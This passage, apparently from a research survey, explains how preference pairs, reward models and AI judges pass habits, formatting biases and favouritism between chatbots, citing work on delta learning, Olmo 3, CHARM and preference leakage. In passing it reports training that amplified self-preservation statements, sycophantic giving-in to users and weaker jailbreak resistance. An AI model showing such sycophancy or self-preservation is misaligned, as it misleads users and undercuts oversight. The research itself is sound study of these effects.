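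When only one answer in a pair contained "AI", that answer won more than 99% of the time. The word would need a score of about 5.8 to explain those wins alone. In the test with similar content, answers with "AI" scored only 0.6 higher on average. The comparison is rough because the two sets of texts differ, but it suggests that most of the advantage in the reward model's scores came from quality and only a little from the word. By the arithmetic of the worked example, even 0.6 would multiply the odds of the habit by about 450 at β = 0.1. Hahm and colleagues set β at 0.001 in their PPO runs, which left almost no restraint on the habit.

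| What the researchers did | Answers with "AI" before | Answers with "AI" after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| PPO or DPO on the model with the built-in link | 19.4% | 100% |
| Best of 16 answers from the same model | 20% | 60% |
| Best of 16, with the link present on all prompts | 45.4% | 97.2% |
| Best of 16, with "AI" answers only slightly better | 11.0% | 33.2% |
| PPO on an ordinary Qwen3-4B | 10.0% | 21.4% |
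| PPO on an ordinary Llama-3.2-3B | 11.0% | 15.0% |

As the habit spread in the PPO and DPO runs, the trained model also won a larger share of comparisons against its starting version. A developer who watched only that figure would have judged the training successful. Best-of-N sampling also amplified nine more worrying habits, including sexist claims, promotion of Tesla, Coca-Cola and Nike, and statements expressing a desire for self-preservation.

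Hahm and colleagues then tested which part of the set-up was responsible. When they wrote a version of the training data in which answers with and without "AI" were about equally good, the habit no longer increased. A slight advantage in quality brought the effect back, as the table shows.

They also replaced their own reward model with four public ones, all of which scored answers without "AI" higher when the content was similar. The share of selected answers with "AI" still rose with the number of candidates, because the reward models selected the better answers and this model rarely wrote a good answer without the word. The reward was not contaminated in this case, so a cleaner reward model can't stop selection from favouring the habit.

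### What happens to an ordinary model

When a developer trains on a rival's answers, its own chatbot doesn't have the rival's link between quality and habit, so the bias can come only from the data. Hahm and colleagues tested this case with two small models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B, which they had fine-tuned on ordinary conversations. They first confirmed that the models' better answers didn't contain "AI" more often. When a public reward model chose the best of 16 answers instead of 4, the share of chosen answers containing the word fell slightly for both models. They then trained new reward models on the biased pairs and ran PPO.

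The habit more than doubled in Qwen, from 10.0% of answers to 21.4%, but rose only from 11.0% to 15.0% in Llama. If the researchers used 500 test prompts, as they did in their main experiments, the rise in Llama is about 20 answers, which is close to what chance could produce. The rise in Qwen is well beyond what chance could produce. Both later figures come from the point in training when the model won most often against its starting version, so they don't show how common the habit would have become with more training.

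This is good evidence that preference data alone can pass on a habit, at least to one model. It is also a reason not to treat the worked example as a prediction. In theory, a bonus of 0.6 should have taken either model close to 100%, even with a much larger β, but both stopped far short. This may be because the best checkpoint came early, or because the reward model gave the word a smaller bonus in their answers than in the test answers.

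Even a small share of biased pairs can amplify a habit. In a further test, Hahm and colleagues mixed pairs in which only the chosen answer had the habit into an ordinary dataset of human preferences. When these made up 5% of the dataset, best-of-N sampling amplified the habit about as much as with the fully biased dataset. A developer who adds a small batch of comparisons won by a rival model could easily reach that share.

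### Attempts to detect and stop it

To look for signs of tampering in the model's answers, Hahm and colleagues sampled 512 answers to each prompt, recorded the network's internal representation of each answer, and tested whether high-scoring and low-scoring answers formed two separate clusters. The test flagged 50 of 200 prompts for the tampered model and 2 for a normal one. The most common word pair in the flagged prompts was "can you". The test was a poor practical detector, with a false positive rate of 56%. It also works only if the trained model produces two distinct kinds of answers, and a chatbot that has learned a rival's habit from preference data may never do so.

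The researchers repeated the whole process, each time collecting new pairs from the best model so far and training a new reward model on the old and new pairs together. By the fifth round, the habit grew much more slowly. The best models used "AI" in nearly every answer, so most new pairs had the word on both sides and its effect cancelled out, as in the worked example. However, the quality of the answers also improved more slowly in that round.

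They also tried three kinds of reward model that other researchers had designed to resist such shortcuts, but none could reward quality without also rewarding the word. With one, which averages the weights of several reward models, the word came to appear in 100% of answers. The other two kept it to 59% and 67%, but the resulting chatbots beat the original only 64% and 70% of the time, compared with over 90% for the chatbot trained with the first.

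### Training on the difference between two models

The link between author and label was accidental in these experiments, but delta learning guarantees it. The developer has a larger and a smaller model answer every prompt and always marks the larger model's answer as chosen. No judge compares the answers, so the label depends only on which model wrote each one.

Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, proposed that a model can improve by learning from the difference between two answers even when it could already write a better answer than either. They trained the 8-billion-parameter model Tülu 3 on pairs of answers from Qwen models with 3 billion and 1.5 billion parameters, labeling the larger model's answer as better. Its average over 11 benchmarks rose from 57.2 to 63.4. The original Tülu 3 preference data, with answers from far stronger models and about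 $10,000 worth of labels from OpenAI's GPT-4o, had brought it to 63.0. GPT-4o's labels matched the size-based labels on 80.5% of the pairs, so the method works even though GPT-4o would have reversed about a fifth of them.

A small experiment in the same paper shows how far a habit can spread. Geng and colleagues counted the bold section headings in Llama-3.2-3B's answers and found an average of 5.9 per answer.

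| Training data | Average number of bold headings afterwards |
| --- | --- |
| Copying answers with 3 headings | 4.4 |
| DPO, 3 headings chosen over 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO, 2 headings chosen over 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO, 3 headings chosen over 3 | 6.1 |

Copying pulled the model towards the three headings in the examples. No answer in the training data had more than three, but DPO took the model far past that, until it turned almost every word into a heading. The model had learned to use more headings, and nothing in the pairs limited how many.

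The optimum formula explains this. If model C writes every chosen answer and model R every rejected one, the reward that best fits the labels is the logarithm of how much likelier C is than R to write a given text. Putting that reward into the formula gives:

π(y|x) is proportional to π_ref(y|x) · (p_C(y|x) / p_R(y|x))^(1/β)

With β = 0.1, the ratio between the two source models is raised to the tenth power. Suppose a habit appears in 30% of C's answers and 20% of R's, and is unrelated to anything else in them. Someone guessing labels from the habit would be right only 55% of the time. But the odds of the habit in C are 1.7 times the odds in R, and the tenth power of that ratio is over 200. A chatbot that started with the habit in 10% of its answers would show it in 96% at the optimum, far more often than either source model.

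In the formula, anything that C and R do equally often has a ratio of 1 and drops out, whatever the value of β. Two Qwen models of different sizes presumably share many phrases and rules, so delta learning has little effect on those and mostly rewards what distinguishes large Qwen models from small ones. When a developer compares its own chatbot with another company's, far less cancels, and the labels can reward any habit that distinguishes the rival. The pressure is weaker if the rival wins only 70% of the time, because answers with the habit then lose 30% of their comparisons.

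### Olmo 3's preference pairs

The Allen Institute for AI soon used delta learning to train Olmo 3, a major open model. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that in about half of the preference pairs for the 7-billion-parameter chat version, Qwen3 32B wrote the chosen answer and Qwen3 0.6B, a model about fifty times smaller, wrote the rejected one. Further training the reasoning version to copy Qwen3 32B's answers had made it worse, but the same answers became useful when paired with much poorer ones.

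For most of the other pairs, a pool of models wrote the answers and GPT-4.1 judged them. The developers had first tried to improve an older recipe by using better models throughout, but this gained nothing. They suspected that the answers had all become too good to differ in any useful way, so they included answers from weak models for every prompt and used the worst answer as the rejected one. A development version of the 7B model averaged 51.9 on nine benchmarks before preference training, 57.4 after training on the judged pairs, 57.6 with the delta pairs and 60.4 with both.

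The wider gap in quality seems to have been worthwhile, but it brought other differences. Larger models wrote longer answers, GPT-4.1 also tended to favour longer answers, and the developers found that models learned to be long-winded as well as better. In a fifth of the delta pairs, the chosen answer was at least 564 tokens longer than the rejected one. For ordinary conversation, the developers kept only pairs whose lengths differed by no more than 100 tokens. This lowered some benchmark scores, particularly in maths, but the shorter answers almost always won in their informal tests, and the model did better in the reinforcement learning that followed.

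The developers could correct for length because they knew to look for it. They also removed chosen answers that mentioned other AI developers but left such mentions in the rejected answers. A reference to Qwen's maker could therefore appear only in a rejected answer, where DPO would discourage it. Neither step corrects for differences that nobody has thought to look for.

### What else is in the difference

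Curci and colleagues suspect that unnoticed differences between answers harm training. They regenerated the answers in an existing preference dataset, using only two models for each new version, and trained several small chatbots on the results. OLMo2-1B gained 4.8 points on average from the original data, which came from many models and a judge, but lost 0.14 points on average with the two-model data. Yet the chatbots trained on two-model data learned to rank their training answers about 27% more accurately. They had apparently learned to tell the two models' answers apart without learning much about quality.

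The paired models' answers were easy to tell apart. In two of the Qwen pairs, the larger model's answer was longer about 82% of the time. Length did not distinguish the OLMo 2 models' answers, so the researchers tested other features of style, such as bold text and hash marks, on school maths problems. A simple classifier that saw only these features was right 83% of the time for one pair of models and 100% for another, compared with 50% by chance.

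When the answers came from nine models instead of two, still without a judge, the average result improved for three of the four chatbots tested. As with UltraFeedback's 17 source models, any one model's habits then appear in both winning and losing answers. But variety doesn't remove habits that better models tend to share, such as writing longer answers, and the nine-model data still produced much worse results than the data with a judge.

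These results are hard to reconcile with the success of Geng and colleagues and of Olmo 3. The studies trained different models with different settings, and Curci and colleagues didn't remove the stylistic features to test directly whether performance recovered. It is safer to conclude that single pairs carry strong clues to authorship than that those clues caused the poor results.

It is also unclear which part of the difference between answers is useful. In *Decomposing the Delta*, Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had one model write all the answers to a set of maths problems, and varied whether the preferred and rejected answers were correct. An 8-billion-parameter model that started at about 71.1% on maths tests reached between 71.9% and 73.0% with every combination. Even training it to prefer wrong answers to right ones helped a little. The researchers conclude that much of the benefit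 comes from the quality of the reasoning, not the final answer. Some of it may also come from the training itself, regardless of the labels, since opposite labels both brought gains. But in Geng and colleagues' experiments, reversing the labels made the model slightly worse.

The clearest evidence that the difference includes unwanted behaviour concerns sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users at the expense of the truth. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) asked models factual questions and, when they answered correctly, told them they were wrong. Olmo 3 7B switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time before DPO and 32% of the time afterwards. Qwen3 32B, which generated the chosen answers in the delta pairs, switched 22.5 times as often as Qwen3 0.6B, which generated the rejected ones.

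Blank and colleagues then retrained the model on the delta pairs alone. It gave in 35% of the time with the original labels and 0.6% of the time with the labels reversed. Since the prompts and texts stayed the same, this shows that the outcome depended on which model's answers won. Copying the chosen answers produced less than half the increase that DPO did. Across 15 models trained on different pairs, the quantity in the formula, the logarithm of the ratio between the two source models' rates, accounted for about three quarters of the variation in the results (R² = 0.76). Larger models in the sample were often more sycophantic as well as more capable, so these 15 cases can't fully separate the effect of sycophancy from that of size.

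The pairs contained no explicit examples of a model giving in to a user who was wrong. Removing the 60,000 pairs that seemed most responsible for the sycophancy didn't reduce it. The pairs that GPT-4.1 had judged, whose answers came from many different authors, raised sycophancy much less than the delta pairs did.

A model can become less safe in the same way. In Geng and colleagues' tests of jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safeguards, the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model resisted an average of 57.6% and the 1.5-billion-parameter one 71.1%. The delta pairs therefore rewarded the answers of the larger, more easily jailbroken model, and Tülu 3's resistance fell from 90.1% to 74.7%. Geng and colleagues suggest that the reversed safety gap caused the drop. It probably wasn't the only cause, because resistance also fell, though less, with two other model pairings in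 which the chosen model was the safer one, and it fell to 79.1% with the original Tülu 3 data. Of the three sets that Geng and colleagues built, the 3-billion-over-1.5-billion pairs gave the best benchmark average, so a developer who chose by that average would have picked the data that weakened the safeguards most.

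## Evidence that reward models favour particular chatbots

If one chatbot's habits often appear in winning answers, a reward model trained on those answers should overrate that chatbot. In *CHARM*, Zhu, Tan and colleagues (2026) looked for this in five public reward models, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The reward models scored 24 chatbots' answers to AlpacaEval, a public set of 805 general instructions. The researchers then compared each chatbot's average score with its Chatbot Arena rating.

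On the whole, the scores followed the votes. The clearest exception was gemma-2-9b-it-SimPO (Gemma-SimPO for short), a small Google model that researchers had trained further on preference pairs with SimPO, a relative of DPO that needs no reference model. Reward models sometimes scored it above chatbots that voters clearly preferred. So did GPT-4, which judges AlpacaEval's own leaderboard:

| Chatbot | Arena rating | AlpacaEval win rate, judged by GPT-4 |
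| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 1285 | 57.5% |
| GPT-4o mini | 1272 | 50.7% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 1269 | 39.3% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 1247 | 40.5% |
| Gemma-SimPO | 1216 | 72.4% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 1201 | 34.9% |

Zhu and colleagues call this model preference bias, meaning that a reward model scores one source model's answers higher than human votes justify.

### The Mismatch Degree

Arena ratings apply the Bradley–Terry formula in different units, with a lead of 400 points meaning odds of ten to one. Two ratings are therefore enough to calculate how often voters should prefer chatbot O, the suspected favourite, to a reference chatbot R:

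P(O) = 1 / (1 + 10^((rating of R − rating of O) / 400))

The reward model implies a win rate of its own, P̂(O), which is the average of σ(score of O's answer − score of R's answer) over all the prompts. The Mismatch Degree (MD) is the gap between the two rates as a share of the largest gap possible:

MD = |P̂(O) − P(O)| / max(P(O), 1 − P(O))

Based on their ratings, Gemma-SimPO should beat GPT-4o mini 42% of the time. Skywork's reward model had an MD of 0.639 on this pair, which implies a 79% win rate for Gemma-SimPO (0.42 + 0.639 × 0.58 = 0.79).

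Zhu and colleagues correct Gemma-SimPO's scores by adding the same constant to each one, chosen so that the average win rate agrees with the Arena ratings. If the Skywork model's preference were equally strong on every prompt, lowering the win rate from 79% to 42% would mean turning a lead of 1.32 points into a deficit of 0.32, so the constant would be about −1.6.

The researchers then had both chatbots answer 20,000 prompts, scored the answers, applied the constant and marked the higher-scoring answer in each pair as chosen. They fine-tuned the reward model on these pairs. As a control, they also fine-tuned it on the same answers without the correction, but this changed little. They tested the resulting models on RM-Bench, where a reward model has to pick the better of two answers that differ only subtly in content while their style varies.

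| Reward model | MD before correction | RM-Bench Chat, before and after | RM-Bench average, before and after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Skywork (built on Llama 3.1) | 0.639 | 68.7 → 73.9 | 69.9 → 71.5 |
| FsfairX (Llama 3) | 0.554 | 62.5 → 64.5 | 67.7 → 68.5 |
| RM-Mistral (Mistral) | 0.528 | 60.8 → 63.2 | 64.7 → 65.2 |
| GRM (Llama 3) | 0.508 | 63.6 → 66.2 | 67.9 → 69.0 |
| BTRM (Qwen2) | 0.162 | 60.0 → 60.2 | 66.3 → 66.0 |

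The gains are mostly modest, apart from the 5.2 points on Skywork's chat score. The reward model with little mismatch gained nothing overall, which is some evidence that the correction removes a real fault. When Zhu and colleagues repeated the procedure on Skywork with other pairs of chatbots, larger mismatches again tended to bring larger gains.

They also used the Skywork model, with and without the correction, to label DPO pairs for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. On IFEval, a test of instructions that a program can check, Qwen followed 72.1% of instructions before DPO, 72.3% after training on the uncorrected labels and 74.5% after training on the corrected ones. With the corrected labels, Qwen followed every instruction in 15 more of the test's 541 prompts than it had before DPO.

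The gain is small and may not come from a better reward. The correction makes GPT-4o mini's answers win more often, so DPO trains Qwen to imitate GPT-4o mini more and Gemma-SimPO less. GPT-4o mini may just be the better model to imitate for following instructions. IFEval also doesn't measure whether Qwen picked up fewer of Gemma-SimPO's traits.

The correction is crude because it penalises Gemma-SimPO's best answers as much as its worst. The chosen answers contained 70% of the emojis in the data before the correction and 38% after it. Those figures are close to Gemma-SimPO's win rates of 79% before and 42% after, as one would expect if it had written nearly all the emojis. The corrected labels therefore train the reward model to penalise emojis mildly, where it previously rewarded them. Even so, the Skywork model's average scores for plain and heavily formatted answers on RM-Bench moved somewhat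 closer together.

### How far to trust the votes

The Mismatch Degree counts any disagreement with Arena voters as the reward model's mistake, but voters may be swayed by style too. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *From Lists to Emojis*, examined about 50,000 Arena battles and found that winning answers averaged 192 words and losing ones 160. Bold text appeared in 7.6% of winners and 4.5% of losers, and lists appeared in 38.8% of winners and 31.7% of losers. These figures don't prove that voters reward formatting, since better chatbots may just use more of it, but a reward model matched to Arena ratings could still take on the voters' tastes.

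Another result from Zhu and colleagues casts doubt on treating Arena votes as the truth. They fine-tuned the Skywork model directly on 55,000 Arena battles. Its chat score on RM-Bench fell from 68.7 to 56.9 and its safety score from 95.9 to 71.7, while the mismatch on Gemma-SimPO fell only from 0.639 to 0.459. They attribute this to the data having too few battles with the overrated chatbot. That could explain why the mismatch stayed high, but hardly why safety fell by 24 points. It seems more likely that Arena visitors reward different things from the benchmark's writers, or that single votes are too noisy to learn from in this way.

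Chatbot ratings also change over time. When Zhu and colleagues checked again, the two chatbots' ratings were about 20 points closer together, and a correction based on the new ratings raised Skywork's chat score by 3.8 points instead of 5.2. They consider the difference negligible. It is negligible for the RM-Bench average, but the 1.4-point difference in the chat score is about a quarter of their largest gain.

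Flaws in the votes could change the size of the overrating, but they are very unlikely to account for all of it. For the Skywork model's 79% to be right, Gemma-SimPO would need a rating of about 1500, more than 200 points above GPT-4o, the highest-rated chatbot in the comparison.

### Why this chatbot

The same Google model without SimPO training had a mismatch of only 0.155 against GPT-4o mini. The Skywork model scored both versions, so most of its overrating comes from something that SimPO training added, not from Google's style in general. Zhu and colleagues then scored all 228 chatbots that had answers on AlpacaEval. Many of the top 60 were small models trained on preference pairs, and they often ranked above much larger commercial models. The researchers conclude that reward models favour a class of chatbots, probably because those chatbots share training methods or datasets.

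Reward models could overrate Gemma-SimPO without ever having seen its answers. SimPO and DPO push a chatbot towards the kind of answer that wins in preference data. If the reward model learned from similar data, or if a similar reward model picked the winners, the chatbot has in effect been trained to score well with that reward model. The overrating would then not show that Gemma-SimPO had contaminated any reward signal. It would still matter to a developer who added Gemma-SimPO's answers to new preference data and let one of these reward models choose the winners, because those answers would win far too often.

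The mismatch also varied by subject, from 0.89 on factual questions to 0.32 on maths and reasoning. If the expected win rate was 42% in every subject, the Skywork model preferred Gemma-SimPO in about 94% of factual comparisons and 61% of mathematical ones. This fits the earlier argument that a habit adds most to the reward where a reward model has trouble recognising a good answer. But a single overall rating can't show how voters would have split on factual questions alone.

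Reward models that give their verdicts in words can have the same bias. On 1,000 prompts, a Skywork model of this type preferred Gemma-SimPO to the much stronger DeepSeek-V3 662 times, while Arena ratings implied about 290. Two models trained to reason at length before answering, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-8B, preferred Gemma-SimPO 213 and 233 times. Zhu and colleagues see reasoning as a promising remedy. However, both models favoured DeepSeek-V3 slightly more than Arena ratings implied, and DeepSeek-R1 was built on the same base model as DeepSeek-V3.

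### What reward models memorise

*CHARM* starts from finished reward models, so it can't show how a preference for particular chatbots forms during training. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, trained their own reward models on human votes and measured how much each verdict depended on having seen that very pair before. They call this counterfactual memorisation:

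memorisation = average probability of the correct ranking with the pair in the training data − average probability without it

Suppose reward models trained on a pair give the rater's choice a 90% chance, and those not trained on it give 40%. The pair's memorisation is the difference, 0.5. If both groups give 90%, memorisation is zero, because other pairs were enough to teach the models to predict that choice.

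To estimate both averages, Verhoeven and colleagues trained the same reward model on 25 subsets of the data, with each pair included in 20 subsets and missing from five. They kept all of one person's votes together so that a reward model couldn't learn someone's taste from some pairs and apply it to the rest. They then trained a small network to predict each pair's memorisation from many features, including length, tone, refusals, the names of the models that wrote the answers, and the gap between the rater's scores. Finally, they used SHAP, a standard method, to divide each prediction among the features.

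PRISM, one of the two datasets, covered 21 source models. In this dataset, the identity of the source models contributed most to the predictions (0.45 on average), followed by the gap in ratings (0.25), length and complexity (0.20), and behaviours such as complying or adding a disclaimer (0.13). The reward models' inputs did not include the source models' names, so the reward models must have detected authorship, or something closely tied to it, from the text.

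The reward models ranked the 21 source models in nearly the same order as the participants did. They were much worse at predicting a participant's choice on unseen pairs when the participant had rejected an answer from a generally popular model. The drop was moderate on pairs from their training data. Verhoeven and colleagues infer that the reward models learned which source models people usually like and memorised the exceptions.

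This is close to what the confound between quality and habit predicts, but much of it is also reasonable, because popular models do write better answers on average. A reward model that judged only the text's quality would produce a similar ranking. The errors on the exceptions are stronger evidence, although any reward model would find an unexpected vote hard to predict.

The main result also looks weaker on another of the paper's measures. Taken alone, source model identity accounted for 2% of the variation in memorisation, compared with 21% for the gap in ratings. Source model identity accounted for much more of the variation in the reward models' performance, 27% on pairs they had trained on and 12% on pairs they had not. It may therefore matter more as a general clue to which response won than as something specific to memorised pairs.

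Compliance was another strong cue for the reward models. They performed much better on pairs in which the chosen answer did what the user asked and the rejected one did not, whether or not they had trained on those pairs. They did worse when the participant had preferred a refusal, and relied heavily on memorisation for votes in favour of answers with disclaimers or the chatbot's remarks about itself. Verhoeven and colleagues conclude that the reward models generalise a preference for compliance to new prompts but have to memorise cases in which refusing was right. Only 1.65% of pairs in PRISM, fewer than 1,000, had a refusal on just one side, so the models had few examples to learn from. A developer whose data contained many wins by a cautious rival chatbot might well end up with a reward model that has the opposite preference.

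### When one model writes every answer

In the other dataset, Community Alignment, Meta's Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct wrote all four answers to every prompt, so reward models couldn't learn from it to favour one source model over another. Instead, they used information about the raters as a shortcut. The gap in preferences mattered most for memorisation, followed by this information, especially whether a rater had no education beyond secondary school.

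These raters' English and choice of topics did not differ noticeably from other people's, but nearly all of them had joined in a second round of recruitment. Verhoeven and colleagues suspect that the reward models had learned to recognise this second group from the prompts and votes. Using a single source model removes one accidental clue, but reward models can then rely on the next most useful one.

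PRISM allows a similar comparison within one dataset, since many of its later exchanges contain two answers from the same model. The reward models did worse on these pairs than on pairs from different models, particularly on pairs they had trained on. This could be because they couldn't use authorship to choose between the answers, or because two answers from one model tend to be closer in quality. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

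All of this evidence comes from a small reward model built on Llama-3.2-1B. Training adjusted only a set of added weights, about 2% of the total. The model picked the right answer in 63% of unseen PRISM pairs. Verhoeven and colleagues deliberately trained for three passes through the data, although accuracy on unseen pairs was best after one, so their reward models probably memorised more than a developer's would. However, training so few weights usually reduces memorisation.

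A shorter run with a 3-billion-parameter model gave much the same ranking of features. The researchers draw no conclusions about models above 10 billion parameters, which might judge content well enough to rely less on authorship, or might recognise authors better. They also stress that their results are associations, since they did not change the authorship of an answer to see whether its score changed.

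### A few hundred pairs can be enough

Zhang and colleagues changed the text directly, though they studied formatting, not authorship. They took answers that contained a list or bold text and paired each with a copy that had only the formatting removed. A reward model that ignored formatting would choose each version half the time.

The researchers started with 71,600 UltraFeedback pairs, none of which contained the format in question. They added a few of the altered pairs, always marking the formatted version as chosen, and trained a reward model built on Llama-3-8B.

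| Biased pairs added | Approximate number | Prefers bold | Prefers lists |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0 | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 100 | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 250 | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 500 | 88.0% | 77.5% |

Each row of added pairs covers two separate experiments, one with bold text and one with lists. About 100 biased pairs were enough to make the reward model clearly prefer lists. Without any biased pairs, it chose bold text in 57.5% of cases. Zhang and colleagues call this significant, but with 200 test pairs it is only just outside what chance would produce.

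The preference also carried over to chatbots' answers. In the earlier version of the paper, *From Lists to Emojis* (2024), a reward model biased towards both bold text and lists picked the best of up to 256 answers by Llama-3-8B (best-of-N sampling). As the number of candidates grew, the share of selected answers with bold text rose from 42.8% to 51.9%, and the share with lists rose from 57.1% to 64.4%. PPO and repeated rounds of DPO on fresh answers increased both formats more than a single round of DPO did. After one round on 20,000 prompts, the model trained with repeated DPO already used about as much formatting as the one trained with ordinary DPO on 60,000.

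A small number of comparisons won by a rival chatbot probably wouldn't have as large an effect. Zhang and colleagues had removed every formatted answer from the base data, so no pair in it showed a list losing. Formatting was also the only difference within each added pair, whereas better content could explain some or all of a rival's wins. The experiment shows how little data a reward model needs to learn to favour a habit when the habit is rare and no other data contradicts that preference. A distinctive opening phrase or an unusual way of refusing could easily meet both conditions, since most other chatbots in the data would never use it.

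### A liking for the author or for its style

A reward model's only input is text, so unless an answer names the chatbot that wrote it, any preference for that chatbot must be a preference for something in its writing. It is still unclear whether a few visible features, such as length and bold text, fully explain the preference or whether some of it remains when those features are equal.

Formatting clearly accounts for part of this preference. Zhang and colleagues trained a reward model to ignore bold text and lists, then re-ranked eight chatbots with it. GPT-4 and Claude models moved up and Llama models moved down, but a small Llama model trained on preference pairs still ranked above a version of GPT-4. Zhang and colleagues suspect that their reward model, which is built on Llama, favours the Llama family. The small model's preference training, which Gemma-SimPO also had, would explain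 the result equally well.

The most obvious formatting features explain little of the mismatch for Gemma-SimPO. According to the 2024 version of the paper, bold text appeared in 87% of ordinary Gemma's AlpacaEval answers and 91% of Gemma-SimPO's, lists in 79% and 76%, and emojis in 6% and 4%. Yet the Skywork model's mismatch was four times as large for Gemma-SimPO as for ordinary Gemma. Emojis are an especially poor explanation for FsfairX, which also overrated Gemma-SimPO. When Zhang and colleagues showed FsfairX pairs that differed only in emojis, it preferred the version without them 85% of the time. The AlpacaEval counts record only whether a feature appears in an answer, so Gemma-SimPO could still be using much more bold text within each one.

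More recent reward models still respond to the writing of particular chatbots. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five, including the leader on the RewardBench 2 benchmark, and found that scores rose or fell with an answer's similarity to specific models' writing. They could reduce the effects of length and expressions of uncertainty by removing a single direction that tracked each feature in the reward model's internal representation. This didn't work well for similarity to a model's writing, which seems hard to separate from content. The result suggests that reward models have no simple internal marker for authorship, though they could still have many small stylistic preferences that add up.

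A reward model may also favour a chatbot because the two are built on related base models. Fein and colleagues cite a finding by Malik and colleagues that reward models rank answers from their own base model's family slightly higher on average. This fits Zhang and colleagues' suspicion about Llama, but it can't explain the overrating of Gemma-SimPO, since none of the five reward models in *CHARM* was built on Gemma.

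A cleaner experiment would separate an answer's content from its style. Researchers could take two chatbots' answers to the same prompts and have a third model rewrite each answer twice, once in the other chatbot's style and once in its original style to control for the effect of rewriting. People would check that the content was unchanged and vote on the new pairs. If the reward model's excess preference followed the style, style would explain it. If the preference stayed with the original content even though voters saw no difference in quality, the reward model would be responding to something less visible. The test would need several rewriting models, since each would leave its own traces in the text. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) isolates single features in this way and compares reward models with people, but it does not exchange whole styles between chatbots.

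That would show what a finished reward model favours, and a second experiment could test whether this preference came from comparisons between chatbots. PRISM already has suitable data. One reward model would train on pairs in which both answers came from the same chatbot, and another on an equal number of pairs from different chatbots, with similar prompts and similar gaps in the ratings. If the second model alone then overrated the chatbots that had usually won, even on answers that people rated as equal, the comparisons between chatbots would be the likely cause.

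## Biases that come from the judge and from the reward model's own base

Even if a developer kept every other company's answers out of its preference data, its reward model could still pick up another model's biases from the judge that labels the pairs or from the base model it is built on. These biases are harder to spot than another model's stock phrases, because the model they come from may not have written any of the text in the data.

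### Preference leakage

A judge can favour a chatbot that learned from the judge's own answers, or from those of a related model. This is called preference leakage, and Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, measured it by keeping the answers fixed and changing the judge. They had OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B each answer the same 30,000 UltraFeedback prompts, and fine-tuned a separate copy of a small model, Mistral-7B, on each set of answers. The three large models then judged the resulting chatbots against one another. On AlpacaEval 2.0, two of the judges gave these verdicts on the same pair of chatbots:

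| Judge | Chatbot trained on GPT-4o's answers wins | Chatbot trained on Gemini's answers wins |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 55.1% | 44.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 36.8% | 63.2% |

Each chatbot wins more often when the model that taught it is the judge. The preference leakage score turns this into a single number:

score = ½ · [(W₁ − A₁) / A₁ + (W₂ − A₂) / A₂]

W is the win rate that a chatbot gets from its own teacher, and A is the average of its win rates from the two judges. For GPT-4o's chatbot the average is 45.95%, so the first term is 9.15/45.95, or 19.9%. The second term is 9.15/54.05, or 16.9%, and the score is the average of the two terms, 18.4%. When the two chatbots are about equally good, the score is close to the number of percentage points the win rate changes when the judge is switched, which is 18.3 here.

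Li and colleagues then loosened the link between the judge and the model that wrote the training answers. These scores are averages over AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, a set of 500 harder questions:

| Relationship between the judge and the model that wrote the training answers | Score |
| --- | --- |
| Same model | 23.6% |
| The writer had learned from the judge's answers, and answered the same prompts again | 19.3% |
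| The writer had learned from the judge's answers, and answered new prompts | 22.3% |
| Same series (for example, GPT-4o wrote and GPT-4 Turbo judged) | 8.9% |
| Same company, different series (for example, GPT-4o wrote and GPT-3.5 Turbo judged) | 2.8% |

The favouritism barely weakened after an extra round of training on other models' answers. It was much weaker between models from the same company, though some of that difference may come from using older judges, whose verdicts are probably noisier.

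GPT-4o and Llama showed almost no leakage as a pair, with a score of −0.1% when the student model was Mistral and 1.7% when it was a larger Qwen model. Every large score in the main experiment involved Gemini. The score compares two judges with each other, so one strongly biased judge is enough to raise it. Three people compared answers to 100 of the questions, and their choices showed that Gemini was the most biased towards its own students and Llama the least.

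The judges showed this bias without recognising whose answers they were reading. When Li and colleagues asked them to identify their own students' answers, they did about as well as guessing. The answers did carry traces of their source, because a small classifier trained for the task told the three students apart 82.4% of the time, against 33% by chance. Rewriting the answers to neutralise their style cut the leakage score for GPT-4o and Gemini from 17.5% to 9.0%. Leakage was smallest on mathematical questions and larger on subjective ones such as writing.

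### From a biased ranking to a biased reward

These experiments measure judges' bias in evaluation. A biased judge can put the wrong chatbot at the top of a leaderboard without changing how any chatbot behaves. The bias enters a reward only if a developer trains on the judge's verdicts, either as labels on preference pairs or as scores during reinforcement learning. UltraFeedback meets this condition because GPT-4 labelled its answers, some of which came from chatbots trained on OpenAI models' text.

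Li and colleagues tested a version of this further step. They first fine-tuned Mistral on answers written by people. GPT-4o and Gemini then each chose between two answers to every prompt, and the researchers ran DPO on each judge's labels, so the resulting chatbots learned from the judges' choices instead of copying their answers. The leakage score averaged 5.2%, with 7.7% on Arena-Hard and 2.7% on AlpacaEval. The AlpacaEval figure is small enough to be chance. When the researchers skipped training and put four of a model's answers in the prompt as examples, the score was −2.7%, which gives some idea of the noise. Labels alone probably pass on a judge's taste, but one round of DPO passed on far less of it than copying did.

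In reinforcement learning the judge scores every new attempt, so its preferences have more chances to affect the model. DeepSeek's alleged use of Claude as a grader would have worked this way. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, Qwen3-4B-Base, with GRPO on medical questions, keeping the rubrics fixed and changing only the judge. On HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, the model scored 0.257 before training and between 0.296 and 0.339 afterwards, depending on the judge. The difference in score between training with the best judge and training with the worst was therefore slightly larger than the gain from training with the worst.

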